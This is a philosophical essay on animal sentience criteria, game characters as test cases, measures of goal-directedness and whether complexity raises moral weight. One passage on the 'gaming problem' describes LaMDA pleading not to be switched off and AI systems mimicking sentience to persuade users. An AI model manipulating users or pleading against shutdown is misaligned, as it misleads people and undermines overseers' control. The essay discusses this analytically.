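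Shore crabs can also use a memory of harm in a trade-off. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, found that crabs were less likely to return to a shelter if the shock there had been strong and the light outside was dim. The crabs were not being shocked while they decided, so they were not just reacting to one.

Seeking pain relief is perhaps the most telling behaviour, since an animal that felt no pain would seem to have little reason to seek a painkiller. Birch and colleagues have high confidence that injured octopuses value painkillers or anaesthetics, but they do not have high confidence of this for any other invertebrate in their review. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* reports an experiment in which injured bees with access to morphine showed no preference for it.

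### The eight criteria

Birch and colleagues wrote their report at the London School of Economics to advise the British government on whether animal welfare law should cover octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They recommended that it should. They looked for eight things in each group of animals:

1. Nociceptors, which are sensory receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses.
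3. Nerve pathways that connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Responses to harm that painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change in the way one would expect if they reduced pain.
5. Trade-offs between harm and reward, flexible enough to suggest that the animal weighs both on a common scale.
6. Flexible self-protection, such as tending the injured part of the body.
7. Learning to associate harm with something neutral, or learning new ways to avoid it. Merely becoming more or less sensitive does not count.
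8. Valuing a painkiller or anaesthetic when injured, for example by choosing it over food.

No single criterion is conclusive. The team calls the evidence of sentience very strong if they have high confidence that an animal meets at least seven criteria, strong if it meets five or six, and substantial if it meets three or four. Meeting two counts as some evidence. If an animal meets one or none, they consider sentience unknown or unlikely.

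The score measures the strength of the evidence, not how much an animal feels or matters. The team had high confidence that lobsters and crayfish meet three of the eight criteria, but that does not make them three-eighths as sentient as an animal that meets all eight. Whenever the team lacked high confidence that an animal met a criterion, the reason was a lack of good evidence, not a clear failure to meet it. Using the score as a moral weight would therefore penalise animals that have been studied less.

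### A worm, a bee, a rat and a guard

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so it is a useful test of how little an animal needs to meet the criteria. It can be compared with a hypothetical guard in a shooter game. When the guard's arm is injured, he holds it and keeps it away from the player. He learns to avoid doorways where the player has shot him. When injured, he also fetches painkillers before food, although they stop his limping without restoring any hit points.

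Before he crosses an open yard to pick up ammunition, the program calculates:

score = 40 − 100 × (expected damage ÷ hit points left)

He goes if the score is above zero. Suppose he can expect to lose 20 hit points on the way. With all 100 left, the score is 40 − 20 = 20, so he goes. With only 40 left, it is 40 − 50 = −10, so he stays behind the wall.

| Criterion | Worm | Bumblebee | Rat | Game guard |
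|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only a code equivalent |
| 2. Integrating brain regions | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Only a code equivalent |
| 3. Pathways between them | Debatable | Not established | Yes | Only a code equivalent |
| 4. Effects of painkillers | Unclear | Not established | Yes | Only a code equivalent |
| 5. Trade-offs | Not convincing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Tending a wound | No good evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
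| 7. Learning from harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | No good evidence | Not established | Yes | Yes |

Birch and colleagues did not grade nematodes, so the grades in the worm's column are only a rough attempt. The worm has neurons that detect harmful chemicals, and it can learn to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. It therefore meets two criteria fairly securely, which would count as some evidence of sentience. It also has a ring of nerve cells in its head, which may count as an integrating brain region if the second criterion is read generously.

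The count of five criteria out of eight for bumblebees comes from *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, a 2024 study which found that bees selectively groom an antenna after a hot probe touches it. On the report's scale, five is strong evidence. ScienceAlert reports that flies and cockroaches meet six. Birch and colleagues say that well-studied mammals such as laboratory rats meet all eight.

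The guard meets all four behavioural criteria, which would give him the same grade as a lobster. He has no nerves, so he fails the other four if we read them literally. But it seems unfair to let those four decide the matter, since they assume the candidate is an animal. If we accept equivalents in code, a function that registers damage can stand in for nociceptors, and the rest are as easy to supply. The guard then meets all eight criteria, like the rat, and a programmer could probably write all the necessary code in a few days.

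This is odd, as the fifth criterion shows. Researchers work hard to find signs that a crab or a bee weighs harm and reward on a common scale, but the guard certainly has such a scale because the formula includes one.

### Why the guard's passes mean less

Hardly anyone would conclude that the guard is as likely to be sentient as a rat. The reason has to do with what makes a behaviour evidence in the first place. Seeing a behaviour should raise our confidence that something is sentient only if the behaviour is more likely in sentient things than in others. In terms of odds:

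new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour if sentient ÷ chance of the behaviour if not)

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of sentient animals tend their wounds and 20 per cent of non-sentient ones do. Seeing an animal tend a wound then multiplies the odds that it is sentient by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If a second behaviour is equally good evidence and independent of the first, seeing both multiplies the odds by 16. This is why researchers look for many different signs.

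The guard holds his arm because a designer wanted him to look convincing. He would do so whether or not the program felt anything, so the chance of the behaviour is 1 in both cases, and seeing it doesn't change the odds that the program has feelings. Adding the painkillers and the doorways doesn't help, because the designer put those in too, and multiplying the odds by 1 eight times leaves them the same. The guard's behaviour is not evidence for or against feelings.

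A rat's behaviour is better evidence of experience than a game character's, partly because rats and humans share ancestry. A rat's neocortex has the same six layers as ours, and the neocortex is the part of the brain most closely linked to experience in humans. When a rat behaves as we do when we are in pain, it would be strange if the cause were completely different. This reasoning is much weaker for bees, since more than 500 million years of evolution separate insects from humans. The argument for bees depends more on the fact that nobody scripted their behaviour, such as weighing heat against sugar, to impress an experimenter.

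Evolution can also produce shortcuts, as with the worm whose hunger makes it notice less danger. An animal might even evolve behaviour that looks like pain without the feeling. Animals therefore differ from the guard only in degree, but the difference is large, because they did not evolve to display the particular signs that biologists would later look for.

Birch and the philosopher Kristin Andrews describe a related difficulty, which they call the gaming problem, in an essay for the magazine Aeon. In an extract published by YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto, they define gaming as non-sentient systems using human-generated training data to mimic behaviour that is likely to persuade people that the systems are sentient. Their example is LaMDA, a Google language model that pleaded not to be switched off. Such a plea is evidence of feeling in a human, but LaMDA had learned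 from text in which humans say such things. Gaming doesn't require an intention to deceive. In another passage, quoted by LSE (2023), they add that persuading users could serve many of the objectives a system might have, even if it felt nothing.

Birch says in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think* that researchers don't need to worry that a mouse knows what humans find persuasive and has decided to use that knowledge.

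The guard hasn't learned from human text, so he is closer to an example in Birch (2024), *Testing for Sentience in AI*, than to the case that Birch and Andrews have in mind. A project at Imperial College London programmed robotic patients to show human expressions of pain when trainee doctors press too hard. Nobody means to fool the doctors, but an unprepared visitor might think that someone was torturing sentient robots. Birch says that the programming destroys the value of the expressions as evidence. The guard's behaviour is more complex than the robots', since his injuries affect his decisions as well as his face, but the designer wrote those decisions too.

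One reply is that if surface behaviour is unreliable, we can examine the processes that produce it. Birch himself recommends looking for "deep computational markers", features of the processing that a system can't fake. He thinks this is very hard with language models because nobody can yet reliably tell which algorithms they have learned in training. *On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to one of his later papers, agrees that tests should include such features. It also fairly points out that bad reasons for thinking a chatbot conscious do not settle whether it is.

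Anyone with the source code can easily inspect an ordinary game character. They might find that the guard never learns and that the designer listed the dangerous doorways in advance, or they might find a learning system like a Norn's.

But even if we know how the guard works, we can't tell whether he feels anything unless we also know which processes produce feelings. We also risk applying a double standard if we dismiss his formula for crossing the yard as only arithmetic. Biologists may one day trace every step by which a bee weighs heat against sugar, and those steps may look like arithmetic too. If a complete explanation ruled out feeling, it would rule out feeling in the bee once we had traced those steps. To treat the two differently, we need to name something in the bee's processing that the guard's lacks.

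The gaming problem is less serious for Tomasik than for someone who values behaviour only as evidence of feeling. He cares about the processes themselves, so it doesn't matter to him that a designer put them there. For him, reading the guard's code shows how much there is to give moral weight to. In the yard example, the processes are a division, a multiplication and a subtraction.

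## Ways to measure the complexity of purposeful behaviour

A division, a multiplication and a subtraction are obviously simpler than the processes behind a bee's behaviour. To say how much simpler, or to rank less obvious cases, we need a scale that applies to both animals and programs. We also need to know whether the scale measures how clearly a system has a goal or how complex its pursuit of that goal is. These are different, since a thermostat clearly aims at a temperature but is about as simple as a goal-seeking system can be. Tomasik's argument depends on a measure of complexity, but most of the careful mathematical work measures how clearly a system has a goal.

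### Three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. On the physical stance, we work from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. On the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without understanding its circuits. On the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and expect it to do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires.

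In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik borrows Dennett's example of a chess computer. Nobody could predict its next move from the voltages in its chips, but if we assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, we can narrow the possibilities to a few good moves.

We can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Dennett takes it towards clams, thermostats, and trees that grow faster when they sense a rival nearby. Tomasik adds a metal washer on a string, which drops back towards the floor whenever someone lifts it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that, in its mathematical framework, we can interpret every system as pursuing some goal in the best way, given some set of beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. For example, we could interpret a Goomba as having the goal of doing exactly what it does. Being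 able to describe something as having a goal is therefore uninformative, and a useful measure has to capture how much the description helps.

### Counting bits

Tomasik tentatively suggests a test based on description length, the number of bits needed to state a model together with the data it leaves unexplained. The intentional stance is justified if

length of the model + length of the data, given the model < length of the raw data

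His example is a moose that wanders about until it finds a river and drinks. If we assume the moose is thirsty and knows roughly where the river is, we can rule out most of the paths it might have taken, so the remaining details take fewer bits to record.

For example, suppose an enemy in a game makes 100 moves, each up, down, left or right. Each move takes 2 bits to record, so the raw record takes 200 bits. Suppose also that it takes 40 bits to state a model in which the enemy takes the shortest route to the player, and another 30 to record where the enemy departs from that model. The total is 70 bits, well below 200, so the enemy easily passes the test.

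A Goomba also passes this test, which is a problem. We could model it as wanting to reach each wall in turn. If this model also takes 40 bits and predicts every move, it is 160 bits shorter than the raw record. But the rule "keep walking, and turn round at obstacles" might take only 10 bits and predict the moves equally well. The goal adds nothing to the rule, so the test should compare the goal model with the best model without goals, rather than with the raw data.

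Tomasik sees a problem with such rival descriptions. A complete map of the moose's nerve connections might eventually describe its behaviour in fewer bits than its beliefs and desires do. The moose would then fail the test because scientists understood it better, even though the moose itself had not changed.

He also suspects that the result depends on how we encode the model and the data. If our language already has a short expression for "chase the player", the goal model might take 5 bits instead of 40. A difference of 35 bits hardly matters over a very long record, but game characters are often so simple that it could decide the result.

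Even with these problems solved, the number of bits saved would not measure complexity. If we watch the same enemy for 1,000 moves, the raw record takes 2,000 bits and the goal model takes 40 + 300 = 340. The saving grows from 130 bits to 1,660, which makes us surer that the enemy is chasing the player, but the enemy is no more purposeful than before.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make the comparison that the Goomba calls for. They move a triangle around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons, and calculate whether its path looks more like the work of an agent, which pursues a goal, or of a device, which merely responds to its surroundings. The calculation has four steps:

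1. Define the devices. A device picks each move using only its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 combinations of these and four possible responses to each, which gives about 280 trillion possible rules.
2. Define the agents. An agent heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest route, but makes mistakes at some rate.
3. Work out how probable the path is if a device produced it, averaging over all the devices, and how probable it is if an agent did.
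4. Start with even odds and update them using Bayes' rule.

A path with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ takes n bits to describe, so this is Tomasik's test with a mechanical rival in place of the raw data. Converted to bits, some of the results are:

| Path | Bits if a device | Bits if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
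| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that turns at walls behaves most like a Goomba. A mechanical rule describes its path in less than half as many bits as a goal of avoiding walls does, although Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid them. By the same reasoning, a falling stone does not count as wanting to reach the earth, as John Searle objected it would, because physics predicts its path better.

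Each bit of difference doubles the odds that a triangle is an agent. Those odds are about 940 to 1 for the triangle that goes straight to a balloon, and about 98,000 to 1 for the one that takes nearly twice as many steps as it needs. The inefficient triangle has higher odds because its path is longer and its balloon is harder to reach, so there is more evidence that it was heading there. The odds measure how confident we should be that something has a goal, not how well or how elaborately it pursues that goal.

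The result also depends on which agents and devices we include. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon, then turns towards another. If we include agents that can change their goals, the agent description takes 44 bits and the device description 93. If we include only agents with fixed goals, the agent description takes 133 bits, so the triangle counts as a device.

A description without goals is also hard to define. If the devices include every possible computer program, one of them works out the shortest route to a balloon and follows it, so it is effectively an agent. The researchers point out that the devices could then imitate any agent using a fixed number of extra bits, and they suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* raise the same problem. The most compact mechanical description of a soldier's behaviour probably includes his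 planner, which searches for ways to reach goals.

### How much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it has a particular goal. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

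A model of a perfect cheese-seeker would predict this mouse badly, because it never expects a mistake. So the researchers build a model for every level of success, each as random as it can be while still getting the cheese that often. They then take the model that predicts the mouse best and compare it with guessing at random:

score = average log probability of the choices under the best goal model − log(1 ÷ number of options)

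With natural logarithms, the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Anything whose choices can't affect whether it gets the cheese also scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

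In one experiment, the researchers made a goal easier by enlarging the target area from one square to as many as four. An ideal player's score for that goal fell because a random player would now do well more often, which makes sense for a measure of evidence.

The measure compares behaviour with chance, not with a mechanical rule, so a Goomba can score very well. If we treat its walking direction as the target, its behaviour is perfectly predictable and it gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that anything with fixed responses is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore allow us to leave out actions and consider only goals about the surroundings, but someone still has to choose which features to include.

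Both of these methods measure how clear a goal is, not how complex it is. The mouse gets the maximum score for making one simple choice correctly. The maximum rises when there are more choices, but making the same easy choice a hundred times would raise it too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for AI agents, lists the complexity of a system's goals separately from its intentionality, which covers having a purpose and sticking to it.

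We could instead use the length of the goal's description, which was 40 bits for the enemy that chases the player. This is closer to what Tomasik needs, but it leaves out how complex the means of reaching the goal are. The goal of winning at go takes no longer to state than the goal of winning at noughts and crosses. Orseau and colleagues point out that a mechanical description of AlphaGo, a program that plays go well, would mostly be a huge list of numbers, although its goal is very simple to express.

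Some philosophers doubt that we can objectively measure even how clearly a system pursues a goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a corridor with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same movements. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a particular formal model fits the system.

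Tomasik could accept most of this, since he also thinks that goals are concepts we impose on mechanical systems. His second premise is only that purposeful behaviour comes in degrees, which requires a rough ordering rather than a measure on which all observers agree exactly. Only a very strange language would make a Goomba's behaviour more complex than that of a soldier in *F.E.A.R.*, or the soldier's more complex than a rat's. But a rough ordering doesn't show whether the soldier's behaviour is a thousandth or a billionth as complex as the rat's, so the objection does rule out any precise figure.

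### Counting behaviours, kinds of learning and neurons

Biologists who compare many species rarely have a complete record of what each animal does, so they often use cruder measures, such as the number of distinct behaviours that observers have listed for a species. Frequently quoted counts are 59 for the honeybee, 22 for the moose, 44 for De Brazza's monkey and 123 for the bottlenose dolphin. If these counts measured complexity directly, the honeybee's behaviour would be more than twice as complex as the moose's.

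A count of behaviours depends on where the observer decides one behaviour ends and another begins. One observer might write "feeds" where another lists biting, chewing and swallowing. Researchers have also watched some species much more than others. The count is even less useful for game characters, because an animator can add ten idle gestures to a guard in an afternoon.

Counting only behaviour that seems to require some intelligence is more informative. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) discusses researchers' counts of innovation, tool use, deception and social learning in hundreds of bird and primate species. It reports that birds and mammals with higher rates of innovation cope better with changes in their environment, so the counts seem to reflect a real difference between species. However, people are still more likely to record clever behaviour in species they study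 closely.

*Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* argues against summarising an animal's behaviour with a single number. It covers only four species, and compares three of them (marmosets, macaques and humans) on 400 measurements of how they recognise objects, which took hundreds of thousands of trials. These measurements preserve much more detail than a single number, but a moral weight has to be a single number, so anyone using them to calculate one would still have to combine them.

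We could also count the kinds of learning an animal or game character can do. It might get used to a harmless noise, associate a smell with danger, discover which action brings food, or copy another animal. The soldiers in *F.E.A.R.* do none of these during play. Norns associate situations with punishment and learn which actions bring rewards. Bees can do both and also learn from one another. This measure seems more relevant than counting gestures, but it gives programs credit too easily. A program that uses the temporal-difference rule, which fits on one line, gets the same credit for learning from reward as a rat.

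Neuron counts have the advantage that nobody has to interpret behaviour. A human brain has about 85 billion neurons and a whale's can have over 200 billion, according to Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter*. *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives about 810,000 for a honeybee worker, 1,150,000 for a drone and 1,200,000 for a cockroach. So the count ranks whales above humans, cockroaches above honeybees, and drones above workers, although the workers do the foraging and look after the hive.

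Many neurons have little to do with complex behaviour. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* explains that larger animals may need more neurons just to control bigger muscles. It also says that a large mammal's brain can be a million times the size of an insect's, though the mammal's range of behaviour is not much bigger. In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue that circuits matter as well as size, and that simple forms of counting, attention and categorisation may need very few neurons. Chittka told Live Science that bigger brains may often be "bigger hard drives, not necessarily better processors".

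The study of bees found that brain size predicts how well they learn. But *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no positive relationship between brain size and the variety of defensive or foraging behaviour in octopuses and their relatives, although a lot of the data was missing. So brain size and behaviour counts don't reliably agree, even within one group of animals.

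Adam Shriver, a philosopher who wrote a report on the subject for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, argues against using neuron counts as a proxy for moral weight. Game characters make the problem especially clear. A first-generation Norn has about three times as many neurons as the worm *C. elegans*, but a Norn's neuron is a few numbers and a rule for updating them, while the worm's is a living cell. Most game characters have no neurons at all, so the count can't distinguish a Goomba from a soldier in *F.E.A.R.*

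In an essay about brain size on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik sketches a measure that adds up abilities such as learning, memory and the integration of information to give a degree of consciousness. The list is sensible, but the abilities have no common unit. A computer can have a billion times more memory than a worm, so memory will dominate the total unless we decide how to weigh it against learning and the other abilities.

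### Five hard cases

The table compares how the measures handle five difficult cases. To pass the first three, a measure must not score behaviour higher for randomness, unnecessary code, or intricate-looking output from a short program. It must also account for the complex purposes a paralysed person can have, and separate a machine that looks up its answers from one that works them out.

| Measure | Random noise | Bloated code | Short program, intricate output | Paralysed person | Giant table of answers |
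|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest known description | Fails | Passes | Can fail | Fails | Fails |
| Odds of agent against device | Passes | Passes | Usually passes | Fails | Fails |
| Prediction beyond chance | Passes | Passes | Depends on the target | Fails | Fails |
| Number of behaviours | Can fail | Passes | Can fail | Fails | Fails |
| Kinds of learning | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
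| Neurons or lines of code | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

Random noise has the longest description. An enemy that moves at random for 100 steps takes the full 200 bits, because no model shortens the record. If a longer description meant more complex purposes, this enemy would rank above one that chases the player. Measures based on goals avoid this mistake, although the test for agents and devices allows only those two options. It therefore gives the random triangle a 92 per cent chance of being a device, even though both descriptions are longer than the raw record.

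Now suppose the enemy takes its moves from the binary digits of pi, two at a time. The program is short, but the moves look random. Anyone who doesn't recognise the digits needs about 2 bits to describe each move, while someone who does can replace the whole record with the program. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest description of every sequence, so a long description may just mean that nobody has spotted the pattern.

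Lines of code have the opposite weakness, since most of a game's code has nothing to do with how its characters behave. Tomasik cites estimates of 136,000 lines for *Quake II*, 601,000 for *Doom 3* and 3 million for *Rome 2*, but the soldiers in *Rome 2* are not 22 times as purposeful as the monsters in *Quake II*. A programmer could also add another million lines that never run. An advantage of measuring behaviour is that such code doesn't affect the result.

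These measures fail badly when a person is paralysed. Like the dog that the vet paralysed, a woman who can't move even her eyes may still be in pain, and she may be thinking about how to get a nurse's attention. Yet she scores 0 on a measure of how much better than chance we can predict her behaviour by assuming she has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goals does not necessarily mean a lack of goals, and her case is an extreme example.

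Rajcic and Søgaard attribute the difficulty to confusing having a goal with being able to reach it. A stone that wanted cheese would behave like any other stone. They discuss a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first measures what a system can do and then how fully it uses those abilities to pursue the goal. This would be fairer to a clumsy mouse, but it wouldn't work for the woman, who has no abilities an observer could measure.

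Less extreme versions of this problem arise in experiments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a target square. The model made more mistakes on larger grids with more obstacles, but that doesn't mean its behaviour was less directed at the target. In another version, the grid contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. A score for reaching the target would count these moves as errors, although they may have been directed at the key.

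In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Its programmers have listed every conversation that could take place within a given time and stored a sensible reply for each point in it. The machine talks like an intelligent person, but Block thinks it is no more intelligent than a toaster. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

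A soldier in a game could work the same way. If he can be in any of eight situations at each step, and his table contains a response to every possible history, then after 10 steps there are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories. After 100 steps there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If someone could fill in the table by running the planner from *F.E.A.R.* on every history, the soldier would fight exactly as the original does without ever searching for a plan.

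Every measure of behaviour gives the two soldiers the same score. Tests of how they would have reacted to different treatment don't distinguish them either, because the table contains those reactions too. It can even contain the behaviour of a Norn that learns from being slapped. Counting lines of code does distinguish the soldiers, but it wrongly ranks the one that uses the table as more complex, because the table is vastly larger than the planner.

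Nobody could build the full table, but small ones exist. When only a few pieces remain, many chess programs look up the best move in a database instead of searching for it. An opponent could not tell from the moves alone whether the program was searching or looking them up.

These last two failures come from looking at behaviour alone. The paralysed woman has purposes that never show in her behaviour, and the table soldier behaves as if he were planning when he isn't. Better ways of recording or compressing behaviour won't fix this. The other failures have different causes. We misjudge noise and the digits of pi when we treat a long description as a sign of purpose, and we misjudge bloated code when we count its parts without asking what they do.

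So a sound measure would have to include what happens inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether changes in a system's internal state are consistent with its having beliefs, updating them and acting on them to reach a goal. Arghal and colleagues looked inside their language model and recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the model's position and the target's. The model's moves broadly fitted the map. The woman might do well on such a test, but it would find no plans in the table soldier.

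Even if we can read a game character's source code, we have to decide what to count, such as the number of goals, how far ahead the character plans, or how much it learns. A chess program may examine millions of positions in pursuit of a single goal, and it has no body to protect. A Norn, a creature in the game Creatures, doesn't plan, but it gets hungry, avoids pain and learns from both. The chess program's planning is more complex, but the Norn has more complex needs, so we can't say which is more complex overall without deciding whether planning or needs matter more.

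## Whether a more complex being's suffering counts for more

Even if everyone agreed that a soldier in *F.E.A.R.* is far less complex than a bee, and a bee far less complex than a rat, we would still not know whether the rat's pain matters more than the bee's. Tomasik's view depends on suffering mattering more in more complex beings. He thinks of a violent death as terrible for the soldier, and his only reason for giving it almost no weight is that the soldier is so simple.

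### Why more complexity might mean more weight

The podcast host Robert Wiblin proposed comparing an ordinary mouse with a "Mouse+", whose brain has everything the mouse's brain has plus a lot of extra machinery. Mouse+ can do everything the mouse can and much more, and perhaps the extra abilities should count for something. Tomasik reports the idea in his Reducing Suffering essay on brain size and calls it a dominance argument. In game theory, one strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better.

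The argument is most convincing when both animals are drowning and we can rescue only one, because Mouse+ would lose everything the mouse would lose, plus whatever its extra abilities let it enjoy. The argument is less convincing about pain. Suppose Mouse+ can also recognise tunes, and a trap catches both animals by the tail and hurts them equally. If we have only one dose of painkiller, it is hard to see why recognising tunes should entitle Mouse+ to it. Some extra abilities, such as being able to calm itself down, would even reduce Mouse+'s suffering. The argument also applies only when one creature has everything the other has, so it can't rank a Norn against a chess program.

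Tomasik's main reason for grading moral weight by complexity is that he sees consciousness as a bundle of abilities, including learning, memory and a model of oneself. More complex brains usually have more of these abilities, and have them to a greater degree. For example, animals that recognise themselves in a mirror plausibly have more self-awareness than animals that don't, so they fit the concept of consciousness slightly better. If having more of these abilities means being more conscious, it is natural to think that it also means having more moral weight.

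Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on one particular ability or computation can't argue this way. Tomasik points out that, on this view, a complex brain would be more likely to have that ability or computation, but a simple brain that had it would be fully conscious. An animal's complexity would then be a reason to be more confident that it suffers, not to care more about its suffering.

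Tomasik suspects that people who treat all conscious minds as equal often picture consciousness as something indivisible that a brain either has or lacks. He thinks that once we understand consciousness as a collection of computations, equal treatment is "almost obviously untenable", because the collections differ so much. This seems hasty, because the strength of a pain might be a physical property of a brain that doesn't depend on how complex the brain is. Temperature is such a property, since a bowl of soup and a glass of water can both be at 60 °C even though the soup is more complex.

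He also compares minds with companies and paintings. Someone who valued the success of companies for its own sake would probably care more about General Electric than about a two-person start-up, because General Electric is "more of a company". Someone who valued art for its own sake might care more about a large, detailed painting than a small, simple one. But we value companies and paintings as onlookers, and nothing matters to a painting itself. When we care about suffering, we are supposed to care about what it is like for the sufferer.

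Tomasik adds that cutting the large painting into four would not make it four times as valuable. Brains seem to be different. He imagines a mad scientist who moves half of your brain into another body, and both halves adapt until there are two people who can live in the world. The law would presumably give them two votes, and most people would agree that the two deserve more concern than the one did, though perhaps not exactly twice as much. Neither has a more complex brain than you had, so the number of subjects seems to matter, unlike the number of paintings.

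A large brain might still count for more if it contained many parts that each resembled a small brain. Tomasik doubts that suffering would then increase in proportion to the number of parts. Suppose a rat's brain contains 1,000 routines, each about as complex as an insect's brain. When the rat hurts itself, many of these routines may keep passing along information as before, whereas an injured insect's brain is busy responding to the injury. The rat's injury would therefore probably involve less than 1,000 times as much suffering as the insect's.

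### Kagan's hierarchy

Shelly Kagan defends a more systematic form of grading in his book *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). He distinguishes moral standing, which a being has if it counts at all, from moral status, which concerns how and how much it counts. He uses "unitarianism" for the view that everyone with standing has the same status, so that similar harms count equally whoever suffers them. He favours hierarchy, the view that people have a higher status than animals and some animals have a higher status than others. In DeGrazia's terms, this is a form of unequal consideration.

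In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of the book, Kagan bases this view on two premises. The first is that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees. The second is that, unless something prevents it, we would expect a being with more of these features to count for more. Tomasik's second and fourth premises are much the same.

In a review of Shelly Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, Sebo (2019) lists four features of an individual, rather than of its species, that Kagan thinks raise its status. They are its capacity for well-being, its capacity for agency, its potential to have a higher status in future, and the fact that it could have had a higher status if things had gone differently.

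Unlike many philosophers who write about animals, Kagan thinks agency can give a being moral standing even if it feels nothing. He understands a desire as a disposition to act in ways that, given one's beliefs, tend to bring something about. He thinks switching off HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, forever would wrong it, even though HAL might feel nothing.

This makes Kagan a potential ally of Tomasik, but he denies that plants have moral standing, so he can't give it to everything that seems to pursue a goal. Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, object that even a thermostat represents the world and acts on it. Kagan replied to them privately that one could require more complexity in how a system represents its surroundings and responds to changes in them, which would include HAL but exclude a thermostat. Brouwer and van der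 Deijl doubt that anyone can draw a principled line between levels of complexity. A soldier in *F.E.A.R.* would be hard to classify because it falls somewhere between HAL and a thermostat.

Kagan's main argument against unitarianism is about fairness. Many people think we should give some priority to those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains far less well-being than a typical person's, so if mice have the same status as people, it seems we should devote enormous resources to mice, for example by "leaving expensive cheeses around for the mice to eat". Kagan finds this absurd, and avoids it by holding that mice have a lower status and therefore a weaker claim to help.

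Brouwer and van der Deijl think a unitarian can resist this. Suppose we have $10 to spend on a malaria net for a person or on good cheese for a mouse. The mouse is worse off, which counts in its favour, but the net may do the person so much more good that it is still the better purchase. There may also be little we can do to improve a mouse's life. This reply seems fair in this case, but it doesn't remove the conflict entirely, since we could imagine a cheap treatment that did a mouse as much good as the net does a person.

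When a person and an animal have the same amount of well-being at stake, Kagan is inclined to think it better to help the person. Sebo thinks we shouldn't trust this inclination, because people underestimate what animals can feel and do, favour their own species, and know that taking animals more seriously would force them to change how they live. We can't correct for these biases just by giving animals more weight than our intuitions suggest, because the same biases affect our judgement of how much more to give. Sebo believes that if we corrected for them properly, the gap in moral status between a human and a fish would close entirely.

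Brouwer and van der Deijl also accuse Kagan of counting the same abilities twice. A person's abilities already explain why she usually has more at stake than an animal, and Kagan uses them again to give more weight to whatever is at stake. They imagine a villain who forces us to inflict a fixed amount of pain on either a human or an animal, and whichever we choose will forget it straight afterwards. The human's ability to appreciate fine art doesn't affect the pain, so why should it affect our choice? The same question arose with the musical mouse, and it is hard to answer from Kagan's two starting thoughts.

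### Counting equal pain equally

In *All Animals Are Equal*, Peter Singer starts with equality among humans. He points out that people differ in intelligence, in moral capacity and even in their capacity for pleasure and pain, so our reason for treating them as equals can't be that they are all alike. He proposes that we give similar interests the same weight, whoever has them. On this view, two pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whether a human or an animal feels them.

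Singer's view, like DeGrazia's model of unequal interests, still allows us to save a drowning person before a drowning mouse without giving the mouse's pain less weight, because the person may have more to lose.

Kagan asks what argument there is for the claim that "pain is pain". In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he adds that we would struggle to show, except by intuition, that the line between sentience and non-sentience matters morally. Singer, in *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, replies that Kagan has misconstrued his principle. Kagan is probably right that we have to rely on intuition somewhere, but his own preference for helping the person relies on it too. The intuition that a pain is bad because of how it feels at least doesn't depend on a flattering view of ourselves.

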